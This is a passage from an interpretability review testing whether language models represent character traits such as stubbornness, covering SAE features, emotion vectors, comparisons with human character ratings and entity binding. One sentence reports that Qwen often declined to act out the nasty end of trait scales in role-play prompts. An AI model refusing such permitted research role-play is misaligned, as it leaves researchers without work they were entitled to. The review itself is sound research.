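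The study's best evidence comes from the feature's activity at full stops. In 346 of the 347 high-trait texts that activated the conscientiousness feature, a full stop was among the three tokens where it was most active. The careless reactions also end with full stops, but only 31 of them activated the feature. The full stop itself can't explain this difference, so it must come from information the model carried forward from the preceding clause. That information could be that the narrator is dependable, or just a count of words like "meticulously" and "organize". A sentence such as "I meticulously organize my excuses for missing the deadline" could distinguish between the two, because it uses those words to describe a narrator who isn't conscientious.

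All the reactions in the published examples are also in the first person, so a feature that passed all these checks might still not activate on text about Marta, whom a narrator describes in the third person.

### Emotions that the text does not name

Researchers have tested emotion features more thoroughly than trait features. The tests are still relevant to traits, even though traits last longer than emotions, because readers infer both from behaviour. In both cases, a researcher could also mistake a feature that responds to words such as "angry" or "stubborn" for one that responds to the emotion or trait itself.

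Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting instead. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. To filter out variation unrelated to emotion, they also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations.

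Their list of emotions includes "stubborn", "obstinate" and "defiant", so there is a "stubborn" vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5, computed from stories that were supposed to avoid the word. The prompt asked for a character who is "feeling" stubborn, so the stories may describe a stubborn mood on one occasion rather than a stubborn person.

Banning a word does not remove the words that usually accompany it. Four of the five published sample stories about calm contain "steady" or "even", as in steady breathing or an even voice. Sofroniew and colleagues say their vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories. They are also unimpressed that similar emotions have similar vectors, since they expect that simply comparing the emotion words might show much the same structure.

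The vectors also promote the words that the stories were supposed to avoid, which is stronger evidence. The "desperate" vector promotes the token "desperate" most, followed by word fragments and related words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". If the stories avoided the word as instructed, the link between desperate behaviour and its name must come from the model.

The researchers then ran the model on many other documents and found that the passages that most strongly activated each emotion's vector illustrated that emotion. Such passages can name the emotion outright, but a further test used 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, someone out of work for 18 months has just received an eviction notice. In another, a dog has died after 14 years. At the colon just before the assistant's reply, the activations generally matched the vector for the intended emotion.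 Some messages do contain related words, such as "grateful" in the one for "loving" and "terrible" in the one for "guilty". The "loving" vector was also active for all 12 messages, including one about a burglar at the door, which suggests that activations at this point partly reflect the tone of the coming reply.

### Changing a dose or adding "not"

A better test keeps the wording almost the same. In one prompt, a user says they feel great and pain-free after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues changed one digit of the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, both in the user's message and just before the reply.

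Counting emotional words cannot explain this result, because the count is the same for both doses and most of the words are cheerful. A pattern that depends on the drug, the amount and the fact that somebody swallowed it is hard to distinguish from an understanding that the dose is dangerous, even if the model learned it from alarmed texts about large amounts of Tylenol. The result does not establish whose fear the vector represents. The user is not terrified, and the researchers interpret the activity as the model's assessment of the situation. A stubbornness feature could likewise be active because a scene evokes stubbornness, without attributing it to anyone.

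The researchers also compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In the early layers, the vector's reading at the emotion word was similar for both. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. The same vector can therefore respond to the word alone in early layers and to the meaning of the whole sentence in late ones.

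Most of the emotion results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best candidate among the published stubbornness features in Gemma 2 9B, no. 7071, is at layer 9 of 42, about a fifth of the way through. If Gemma processes negation as Claude does, no. 7071 may respond to "not stubborn" almost as strongly as to "stubborn". That result would be weak evidence about features in later layers, where a search for the trait has a better chance of succeeding.

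### Scenes without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, applied a stricter ban on vocabulary, writing 96 scenes without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. One shows grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Each of eight emotions appears in three subject areas, so that a probe can't simply associate grief with funerals. Another 96 scenes cover the same areas without emotional content.

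In six versions of Llama and Gemma models, probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random emotional scene a higher score than a random neutral one, so guessing would give 0.5. Vivid, complicated scenes without emotion scored 0.04, while emotional scenes scored 0.999. The probes were worse at identifying which of the eight emotions a scene showed when the text did not name it, with AUROC falling by 4.6% to 6.7% in the smallest models and by 1.1% to 1.9% in the larger ones.

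Keeman concludes that the models do more than spot keywords. The evidence is convincing for explicit emotion words, but the keyword program used to check the scenes covered only about 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions, plus some positive and negative words. It probably did not include words like "urn", which suggests grief without naming it. The probes also reached their perfect score in early layers, which suggests that something fairly simple is enough to tell that a scene is emotional. Running the same probes on a network with random layers would show how much these other words can explain.

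For stubbornness, the relevant comparison is between Marta and somebody who is angry, determined or in a hurry. This is harder than telling her from somebody who is buying bread, which might only require noticing a conflict. It requires something closer to the trait, and models may rely on trait words instead.

A trait version would also need many passages. Keeman's set had only four scenes for each combination of emotion and subject area. According to *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), which introduces a larger set of 480 items, that was too few to compare how the model arranges the emotions. The test could reliably detect only differences in cosine similarity of 0.009 or more, and the observed differences were between 0.001 and 0.005.

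### Reasoning features that responded to phrases

The strongest evidence that features respond to words comes from work on reasoning. Several research groups found SAE features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, and interpreted them as reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that an SAE's sparsity penalty can favour a recurring word over the concept that goes with it.

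Their argument is easy to apply to stubbornness. Suppose that every text about a stubborn person contains "refused", which adds 1 along a single direction. Suppose the stubborn behaviour also has a total strength of 1, but takes so many forms that the model spreads it over 100 other directions, with 0.1 along each (the squares sum to 100 × 0.1² = 1). If the directions are all perpendicular and all in the dictionary, the penalty λ Σ |f_i| reduces each strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, "refused" keeps a strength of 0.8, while each of the behaviour's strengths falls to zero. If the model had spread the behaviour over only four directions, with 0.5 along each, each would have kept 0.3.

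Ma and colleagues prove a general version for strengths that vary at random. If the varied part has strength b and spreads over n directions, the expected squared strength that survives is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With the numbers above and n = 100, u is 2 and at most about 5% survives. The bound falls exponentially as n grows. They prove a similar result for TopK, where a fixed number of active features can capture only a shrinking share of the varied part.

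The theorem assumes that the varied part has no direction in common, which may not hold for traits. If a model adds the same stubbornness direction for toddlers, generals and Marta, that direction is as constant as the word "refused", and an SAE can keep it just as easily. The theorem describes what an SAE would do to a trait if the model represented it in a scattered way, much like the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe, but it cannot show that the model does so.

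The experiments depend less on this assumption. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 samples of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, and selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two sets. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning samples. They then inserted a few of these tokens, typically three, into 64-token samples of web text. If a feature represents reasoning, adding "wait" and "let" to a news report should not activate it much.

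Across the 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset in the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the candidate features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, and 23% to 66% by at least 0.8, a large one. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so a few very active features account for much of the apparent match.

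When the inserted tokens did not affect a candidate feature, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what pattern the feature might detect and had up to ten rounds to produce counterexamples. It wrote texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and these counted as counterexamples if they activated the feature at more than half its previous maximum. It also paraphrased the reasoning samples that activated the feature most, and these counted if activation fell below 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 features examined this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

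One of these features, in Gemma 3 4B, was active on sentences in which somebody has to do one thing before another. It responded to instructions for tourists crossing a jungle to reach a ruined temple, but not to a paraphrased explanation of how image-captioning systems work. It is debatable whether planning a route counts as reasoning, and some of the other counterexamples are debatable for similar reasons.

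The standard is also very strict. Huang and colleagues found that rare features in some SAEs become inactive on a third to a half of paraphrases, so a persistent search will often find a paraphrase that deactivates a feature. It would help to know how many uncontroversial features would pass the same test. Ma and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out features that respond to both phrases and reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features. Their results therefore count against the strong version of a feature view much more than against the moderate one.

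### How much of this applies to traits

Zhang and colleagues selected trait features with a method similar to the one that failed for reasoning. Both methods start from the features that differ most between two groups of texts, and both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although with different SAEs. At the layer Ma and colleagues examined, inserted tokens affected 77% of the candidate features from one dataset and 59% from the other.

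The trait features are probably more reliable than features found by comparing solutions to mathematics problems with web pages, because Zhang and colleagues compared reactions to the same situation. Mathematics solutions and web pages differ in subject, format and style, and each difference can produce a spurious feature. But the two reactions in a pair still use different words, and Zhang and colleagues do not report inserting the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into unrelated text. A simple check would be to see whether the agreeableness feature activates on a washing instruction such as "Rinse the wool gently".

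The insertion test must be changed for traits because adding the word "stubborn" to a text can add a stubborn person, as in "the stubborn baker", and a trait feature should respond to that. Adding "wait" to a recipe, by contrast, does not turn the recipe into reasoning. A test for stubbornness should instead insert words that often accompany the trait without naming it, such as "refused", "again" and "anyway".

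Representing traits may also help a model more than representing reasoning does. A character's trait helps predict what the character will do. A model can reason without any feature that marks a text as reasoning, just as a person can do a sum without thinking about arithmetic. The failure to find reasoning features is therefore only modest evidence that the search for trait features will fail too.

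In Gemma 2 9B, the model with feature no. 7071, inserted tokens had a large effect on only 6% to 8% of the reasoning candidates, a much smaller share than in the newer Gemma 3 models. But the 40 remaining features that Ma and colleagues examined in Gemma 2 9B all failed the search for counterexamples.

### Testing a stubbornness feature on Marta

In an equivalent test for stubbornness, a researcher would first choose the feature and then test it on passages not used to choose it. Besides rewording the bridge passage, the researcher could change it in the following ways.

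| Text | If the feature tracks the trait | If it tracks word patterns |
|---|---|---|
| "The forecast had warned of rain twice. It rained anyway." | inactive | active, because of "warned", "twice" and "anyway" |
| The bridge passage, after a new first sentence: "Marta was the engineer who had come to repair the bridge." | much less active than on the original | about as active as on the original |
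| Nine people warn Marta instead of two. In one version she drives on, and in another she turns back. | more active if she drives on, but not if she turns back | more active in both versions |
| "Nobody could call Marta stubborn. At the first warning, she turned back." | inactive by the end, at least in late layers | active at "stubborn" and possibly afterwards |

The engineer is the most useful case. The warnings and Marta's response are word for word the same, but an earlier fact makes her drive to the bridge sensible. That fact has to come first because the activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token. The nine warnings correspond to the Tylenol dose, and the version in which Marta turns back checks that the feature isn't just tracking the number of warnings.

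If the features are artifacts of the method, the results should change with the dictionary's random seed, and a network with random layers should do about as well as a trained one. An SAE's cutoff can switch a feature off for reasons unrelated to meaning, so the researcher should also measure the activations' projection onto the feature's direction.

No published study appears to have run this combination of tests on any trait, including stubbornness. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their texts but let trait words back in. Suh and colleagues used stories without trait words but measured only the model's output. Sofroniew and colleagues computed a "stubborn" vector from stories that avoid the word, but their test with unnamed feelings covered 12 other emotions. Their story prompt and list of topics are public, so other researchers could compute a similar vector in an open model and test it on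 the Marta example, with and without the engineer's job.

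## How trait directions compare with human judgements of character

Tests of single features leave out people's knowledge of which traits tend to go together. For example, *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people often rate the same fictional characters as introverted and as subdued or reserved. Psychologists call such expectations an implicit personality theory. They let a reader who knows only that Marta is stubborn guess what else she might be like.

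If a model represents traits, its trait directions should relate to one another much as the traits do in human judgements. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing 385 directions from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with millions of human ratings.

### The human ratings

The ratings come from an online quiz run by the Open Source Psychometrics Project. Visitors pick the fictional worlds they know and rate characters from them on scales from 1 to 100 between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. The November 2023 release has 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales, from about 3.4 million anonymous respondents. Each respondent rated only about 20 combinations of character and scale, so the reliability comes from averaging across respondents. The typical average combines 26 ratings.

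Geng and colleagues dropped scales about things like age, looks or occupation, scales that used emojis, and scales on which too few characters scored near either end. That left 414 scales and 2,000 characters. They split the respondents randomly into two halves and calculated how the scales related to each other in each half. The two sets of relations correlated at 0.998. The ratings are therefore a very stable record of shared impressions, though Geng and colleagues don't claim that these impressions capture what the characters are "truly" like.

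### Comparing two sets of relations

The model's trait directions come from role-play. A typical prompt gave the model the role of Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning, and put it in a situation that mentioned neither pole of the scale. The five characters for each pole were the ones human raters had placed closest to it. GPT-4.1-mini selected which answers to keep. In a sample that four people checked, 79% of the answers it kept showed the intended pole, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite pole. Enough answers passed this selection for 385 of the scales.

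A scale's human ratings are a list of 2,000 averages, and a trait direction is a list of 3,584 numbers, so nobody can compare the two lists directly. But it is possible to compare the relations within each set. Suppose people have rated four invented characters on three scales:

| Character | Stubborn (vs. compliant) | Grumpy (vs. cheery) | Diligent (vs. lazy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sea captain | 80 | 80 | 40 |
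| teacher | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| lodger | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| page boy | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Every scale has an average of 50. To correlate stubbornness with grumpiness, subtract 50 from each rating, multiply the matching differences, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

(30 × 30 − 10 × 10 − 10 × 10 + 30 × 30) / (√2000 × √2000) = 1600 / 2000 = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0 for stubborn and diligent, and −0.6 for grumpy and diligent.

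Suppose a model's directions are (1, 0) for stubborn, (0.6, 0.8) for grumpy and (0, −1) for diligent. The middle column below gives their cosine similarities. (Geng and colleagues correlated the directions instead, which made almost no difference to their results.) The right-hand column is for a worse model, whose "stubborn" direction is a copy of its "grumpy" direction.

| Pair | Human ratings | Model | Model that copies "grumpy" |
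|---|---|---|---|
| stubborn and grumpy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| stubborn and diligent | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| grumpy and diligent | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The final step is to correlate a model's column with the human column. The result, called the Mantel statistic, is 0.99 for the better model and 0.90 for the one that fails to separate stubbornness from grumpiness. Three pairs are far too few for a serious test, but such an error can also go unnoticed with many more traits. With 385 scales, each scale appears in only 384 of the 73,920 pairs, or about 0.5%, so a model could get stubbornness completely wrong with little effect on the statistic.

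### How closely the model matches

The Mantel statistic for the real data was 0.765. Geng and colleagues shuffled the trait labels on the model's side 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a value close to that. The shuffled values had a standard deviation of 0.0037.

Some of this agreement could come from near-synonyms, because any system that represents "mean" and "cruel" as similar will get that pair right. Geng and colleagues therefore grouped scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more in either direction, and removed every pair within a group. About 79% of the pairs remained, and agreement fell only to 0.708.

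They also scored each scale separately by correlating its relations to the other scales in the human data with those in the model. The median correlation was 0.80. Empath–psychopath scored highest, at 0.923, with mad–glad and bitter–sweet close behind. Activist–nonpartisan scored lowest, at −0.142. Other scales near the bottom, such as Coke–Pepsi and Greek–Roman, hardly describe character.

The paper prints only the 15 best and 15 worst scores, and "stubborn" is not a pole of any of those scales. The full ranking is in the code that Geng and colleagues released. If one of the other 355 scales measures stubbornness, its score is between 0.300 and 0.907, a range too wide to show whether the model handles the trait well or badly. The closest scale in meaning on the printed lists is resigned–resistant, which scored 0.197. That low score is a reason not to assume that the high overall match extends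 to stubbornness, but it is weak evidence, because resisting something is often reasonable and "resigned" describes a mood as much as a trait.

### What the prompts supplied

Geng and colleagues stress that they built each direction separately, without telling the model how traits relate. However, some of that information entered the directions through the choice of characters. The two ends of the 385 scales had 3,850 places for characters, filled by only 877 different characters, so each was used about four times on average. If human raters put the same characters at the kind end of one scale and the gentle end of another, the model plays the same characters for both, and the two directions will be similar partly because of this overlap.

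A comparison of three kinds of prompt gives an idea of how much this matters. It covers the 220 scales for which all three produced enough usable answers.

| What the prompt named | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|
| the trait only | 0.635 |
| the character only | 0.707 |
| both | 0.775 |

The 0.635 figure is probably the fairest estimate of what the model contributes by itself, because the prompts behind it did not use the human ratings to choose characters. It is lower than the headline figure but still far above chance. Geng and colleagues preferred prompts with characters because the model often declined to act out the nasty end of a scale when a prompt named only a trait. This left 18 of 54 morally loaded scales without enough answers for that end.

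When a prompt names the trait, as in "cunning", the resulting direction may partly reflect the word itself. The researchers averaged activations over the answer, but attention can carry information from the prompt into every token of the answer. Prompts that named only a character avoid this problem, but the researchers relied on the human ratings to choose the character. A cleaner method would be to have the model write answers using prompts that name only the trait, then record its activations as it reads those answers without the prompts.

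### Warmth and competence

Among the 385 directions, the competence axis accounted for 37% of the variance and separated knowledgeable from ignorant, diligent from lazy and precise from vague. The warmth axis accounted for 22% and separated warm from cold, forgiving from vengeful and cheery from grumpy. No other axis reached 10%. The competence and warmth axes closely resemble those that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 in people's judgements of which traits are similar.

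The match does not depend entirely on the largest axis. After Geng and colleagues removed it from every direction, the Mantel statistic was still 0.614. But two broad axes describe stubbornness poorly. A stubborn person may be rather cold and of average intelligence, and so may a selfish or sulky one. The difference between these traits must lie in the remaining 41% of the variance, which is spread over many axes. It takes 21 axes to account for 90% of the variance.

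The competence axis, the largest in Qwen, may also partly measure how far a role takes the model from its normal manner. In the three larger models that Lu and colleagues studied, the main axis of traits ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. They interpret it as similarity to the model's usual assistant persona, which is also typically diligent and precise. The two readings are compatible, since the assistant is supposed to be competent. Lu and colleagues also repeated their analysis with roles instead of traits in Gemma 2 27B before post-training and found nearly the same axes, so post-training probably did not create them.

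Human ratings of character are also hard to interpret. *Ousiometrics* (2021) proposes that word meanings vary mainly in power, danger and structure, and reports that the three main dimensions in the same quiz's ratings of characters correspond to these. This may be because people judge characters and words by the same standards. Or, in line with D'Andrade and Shweder's argument, raters who remember a character only vaguely may fill in the gaps from what the words on the scale suggest.

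### Would plain word embeddings do as well?

A model's embeddings, its starting numbers for each token, already reflect which words appear in similar contexts. If they matched the human structure as well as layer 20 does, the match at layer 20 would be no evidence of what the model infers from a character's behaviour. Geng and colleagues do not report this comparison. They mention Cutler and Condon's work but do not measure how far relations between trait words could explain their own result. Their control for near-synonyms does not rule out this explanation, because embeddings also capture looser relations, such as the one between "grumpy" and "lazy".

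Research on emotions has made more progress. Sofroniew and colleagues compared 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the main axis, which explained 26% of the variance, ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second axis explained 15% and separated serene states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older human study, positions on these axes correlated with people's ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81 and of arousal (how intense it is) at 0.66. The vectors also grouped similar emotions together, such as sadness with grief and anger with hostility. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embeddings model might find a similar structure in the stories used to derive the vectors.

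Hollowell (2026) tested that expectation in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories following the original design and computed emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B, a model without post-training. He then repeated the procedure using only Gemma's embeddings for the words in the stories. In a check of 300 stories, none contained the name of its own emotion, so any structure in the embeddings had to come from the other words.

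| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| correlation of the main axis with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| correlation of the next axis with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| variance on the two axes | 23.1% and 14.5% | 26.7% and 13.4% |

The expectation was right about much of the structure. Hollowell compared all the relations among the 171 vectors at the two depths and found a similarity of 0.882, where 1 means identical. This is about as high as the similarity between layer 31 and the model's first twelve layers. But arousal was nearly absent from the embeddings, and the match with valence improved by half. Much of the change came between layers 22 and 26, where the relations among emotions quickly became almost the same as at layer 31, so those layers evidently do more than average the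 words.

Arousal is also the fragile part of the result. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. He thinks the smaller set explains why Sun and colleagues, who also used 27 emotions, found no single axis for arousal in three other models. Hollowell also reports that Van der Ben and colleagues got peak correlations of 0.17 to 0.21 from one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 from another. Whether an axis appears can therefore depend on the list of concepts and the choice of texts, and the same may be true of the axes that Geng and colleagues found.

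For traits, the nearest thing to the missing baseline is *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), which draws on a survey where 1,750 Americans rated ordinary words such as "army" and "winter" on scales including kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each of 28 scales, Kozlowski and colleagues computed a direction from the embeddings of ten pairs of opposites in Gemma 3 12B. The cosine similarities between these directions correlated at 0.76 with the relations between the scales in the survey. They found similar but somewhat weaker patterns in other models, including Qwen 2.5 7B.

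That figure is almost the same as the 0.765 of Geng and colleagues, and it comes from a model's embeddings, before its layers had processed them. The similarity is partly luck, since one study compares 28 scales for words and the other 385 scales for people. Matching a few scales that mostly separate good things from bad ones is probably easier than matching hundreds of finer ones. But embeddings alone can produce a correlation of this size, so it can't by itself show that a model's layers have computed anything about character.

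Running the baseline for traits would take little work. A researcher would look up Qwen's embeddings for the words in the model's existing answers, average them for each end of a scale, subtract one average from the other, and compare the resulting relations with the human ratings. Hollowell's results suggest that this baseline would reproduce the warmth axis fairly well, because the axis is close to valence and includes scales such as joyful–miserable. It is harder to guess whether the baseline would reproduce the competence axis or the smaller differences that separate stubborn from sulky.

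### Reading character from quoted lines

Geng and colleagues also tested whether their directions work on text that the model did not write. They collected at least 300 words of dialogue from Wikiquote for each of 256 characters. They had not used any of these characters to compute the directions, and the dialogue contained almost no explicit trait words. For each character, they averaged the model's activations at layer 20 over the quoted words and correlated the average with every trait direction. This gave a personality profile of 385 numbers, which they compared with the character's human ratings.

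The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.328. It was 0.403 on the 195 scales whose relations to other traits best matched the human ones (above 0.8). Geng and colleagues chose these scales without looking at the dialogue. On these scales, 93% of the characters had a positive correlation and 35% had one above 0.5. The correlation for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* was 0.77.

The test is valuable because the text contains neither the instructions nor the names of traits. Qwen may still have recognised some of the quotations, since Wikiquote collects famous lines and many pages discuss what Michael Corleone is like. The failures described below suggest that recognition does not fully explain the results, because a model that only recalled characters' reputations should not score well-known characters as the opposite of what they are known for.

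A more serious problem is that some agreement could arise even if the method could not tell one character from another. If it gave every character the same profile, such as brave, clever and rather serious, most of the correlations would still be positive, because many leading characters in fiction are somewhat like that. As a check, Geng and colleagues shuffled the traits 10,000 times, and no shuffle matched the real median. But shuffling would also ruin the agreement produced by a single fixed profile, so this check does not rule one out. A shared profile is a realistic possibility because activations for different texts usually have a lot in common, and the published method does not subtract that common part.

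Shuffling the characters would be a better check. If Michael Corleone's lines predict his own ratings no better than Aladdin's, the method captures only what fictional characters are like on average. Geng and colleagues show good results for eleven further characters, both heroes and villains, which makes it less likely that the method gives every character the same profile. But the median of 0.403 doesn't measure how much of the agreement is specific to each character.

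### How characters talk and what they are like

For 18 of the 256 characters, the correlation on the 195 scales was negative. Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to the method picking up how a character talks, which can differ from what the character is like.

The clearest reported case is Little John from *Robin Hood* (−0.51), whom people see as a warm companion. His lines are blunt, and the method scored him as cold and self-interested. Aladdin (−0.26) talks cleverly and was scored as studious and disciplined, although viewers know him as a spontaneous goof-off. Denny Crane, a declining and absent-minded lawyer in *Boston Legal* (−0.29), speaks so confidently that the method scored him as focused and precise. Viewers can correct these impressions because they also see what the characters do.

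All three errors make a character seem colder or more serious than people find him. A fixed profile of a serious person would also produce this pattern. Comparing the three characters' profiles with one another would help separate the two explanations.

If Geng and colleagues are right about the cause, the method would be particularly unreliable for stubbornness. A stubborn driver might politely thank everyone for the warning and drive to the bridge anyway. Her words would suggest that she is agreeable, and only her action would show that she is stubborn. The bridge passage is even harder for directions computed from first-person answers, because Marta does not speak in it. A fair test would use two versions of a story with identical dialogue, one where the character takes the advice and one where she ignores it. If the reading along the stubbornness direction rose only when she ignored it,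 the direction would be tracking more than how the character talks.

### Other models

Geng and colleagues say the two main limits of their work are that they studied one model and did not test whether it uses the structure they found. They expect other systems trained on human language to arrive at the same axes. Nobody appears to have used another model to repeat the comparison with human ratings of characters, but several studies cover parts of it.

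Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, extended the survey comparison from embeddings to the middle layers of two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, using 360 words and 32 scales. In all four, the angles between the models' directions closely followed the correlations in the survey. A match of this general kind is therefore probably not limited to Qwen 2.5. Lu and colleagues found that a few axes dominated among traits in all three models they studied, but did not compare the axes with human ratings. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that directions for broad personality traits overlap, for example those for agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective.

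Kozlowski and Boutyline also come closest to testing whether a model uses such a structure. They moved a word's activation along one scale and measured how the model then rated the word on other scales. The more closely two directions were aligned, the more a push along one changed the rating on the other, so making "piano" more beautiful would tend to make it softer too. Both the intended effects and the side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion-parameter one. The corresponding experiment for traits would make a character more stubborn and check whether the model also rates her as grumpier, by about as much as human raters would.

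## Whether the trait is attached to the right person

Geng and colleagues analysed each character's quoted lines separately, so their method did not need to identify which person a trait belonged to. Most stories, however, contain several people. If a model's stubbornness feature marked only the topic, it would not help the model predict that stubborn Marta, rather than her brother, will reject the next piece of advice.

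Two versions of the story can separate a topic feature from one tied to a person. In version 1, Marta drives to the bridge and her brother turns back. In version 2, they swap roles. Both versions end with "A week later, Marta and her brother had breakfast", and the researcher reads the feature at each of the two mentions in that sentence. If M and B are the readings for Marta and her brother, the strength of the link to the person is

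link = ½ [(M₁ − B₁) − (M₂ − B₂)]

Suppose that stubbornness adds 4 to a reading and that the name "Marta" adds 1 whatever she does.

| Feature | M₁ | B₁ | M₂ | B₂ | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marks the topic | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| tied to the person | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The subtraction removes any constant effect of the name, or of mentioning Marta first. In version 1 alone, even the topic feature is higher for Marta than for her brother, and a researcher could mistake this for a link between the trait and the person.

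### How a model can link a property to a person

Researchers call this kind of link "binding". *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gave early evidence for it in BART and T5, two older transformers trained only on text. A linear readout of the activations recovered each entity's current properties and relations as the text went on. Editing those activations predictably changed what the models wrote next.

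In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model uses tags, which they call binding IDs, to track which attribute belongs to which entity. In "Marta is stubborn. Her brother is obliging", the model would add one binding ID to the activations at "Marta" and "stubborn" and a different one to those at "brother" and "obliging". To answer a question about Marta, it would look for the attribute with her binding ID. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations of two attributes, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity. The pairs would have changed if the model had relied on where the attributes stood in the text.

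Attention can perform this kind of lookup. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's activation. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value it receives. A later mention of Marta could therefore produce a query that matches the key of an earlier token holding information about her, and attention would copy that information to the later mention.

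### One lookup, step by step

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces a complete lookup in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds. In a simplified example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

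1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" contain ordering IDs, which mark them as the second character and the second object.
2. Attention copies these IDs to "coffee", where they serve as an address. Next to them is another ID, which marks coffee as the second drink. The activation at "coffee" holds all of this in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention brings a further copy of their IDs to the last token before the answer. This copy works as a pointer. It matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink".
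4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds "second drink" but not yet "coffee". Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that ID to find the second drink and fetches the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues tested the last step by running the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea, and pasting the activation of its last token into the run on the original story. Pasting it in after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The pasted activation held "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. A model that carried the word "tea" forward would not have answered "beer".

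Some of the stories also state whether one character can see what the other does. For these stories, the model uses an additional lookup, in layers 24 to 31, to account for what the observer has seen. Judging stubbornness depends on this kind of information too, because a driver who never heard the warnings isn't stubborn for not following them.

Stubbornness is harder to look up than coffee, though, because no single token in the bridge passage names it. The model would first have to infer it from what Marta does and then store the result somewhere, perhaps at the full stop. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might do this in advance because, while processing a story, it has no access to what it will have to predict later, so it helps to store information that could be useful for many purposes.

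### Longer lists of people

Ordering IDs work well for two characters but not for twenty. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of facts such as "Ann loves ale". With 20 facts in a list, position fully controlled the answer only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position explained about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring facts.

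The models compensated for this with two other kinds of lookup. For "What does Ann love?", they could search for the clause containing "Ann" and take the drink from it. "Who loves ale?" needs a different method. Attention only draws on earlier text, so the activation at "Ann" can't contain "ale", which comes later. The models instead used a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". A formula combining all three mechanisms matched Gemma's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.5).

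By the same reasoning, "What is Marta like?" and "Who is stubborn?" may depend on different mechanisms, so a model could answer one well and the other badly. Long texts add another difficulty. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread 10,000 tokens of filler between the facts, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first fact, and the lookup by name became weaker. Novels are much longer, but they repeat their characters' names, which should help. A model that mixed up the characters might attribute Marta's stubbornness to someone introduced just after her. This binding failure would not show that the model had failed to represent stubbornness.

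### Two people with different emotions

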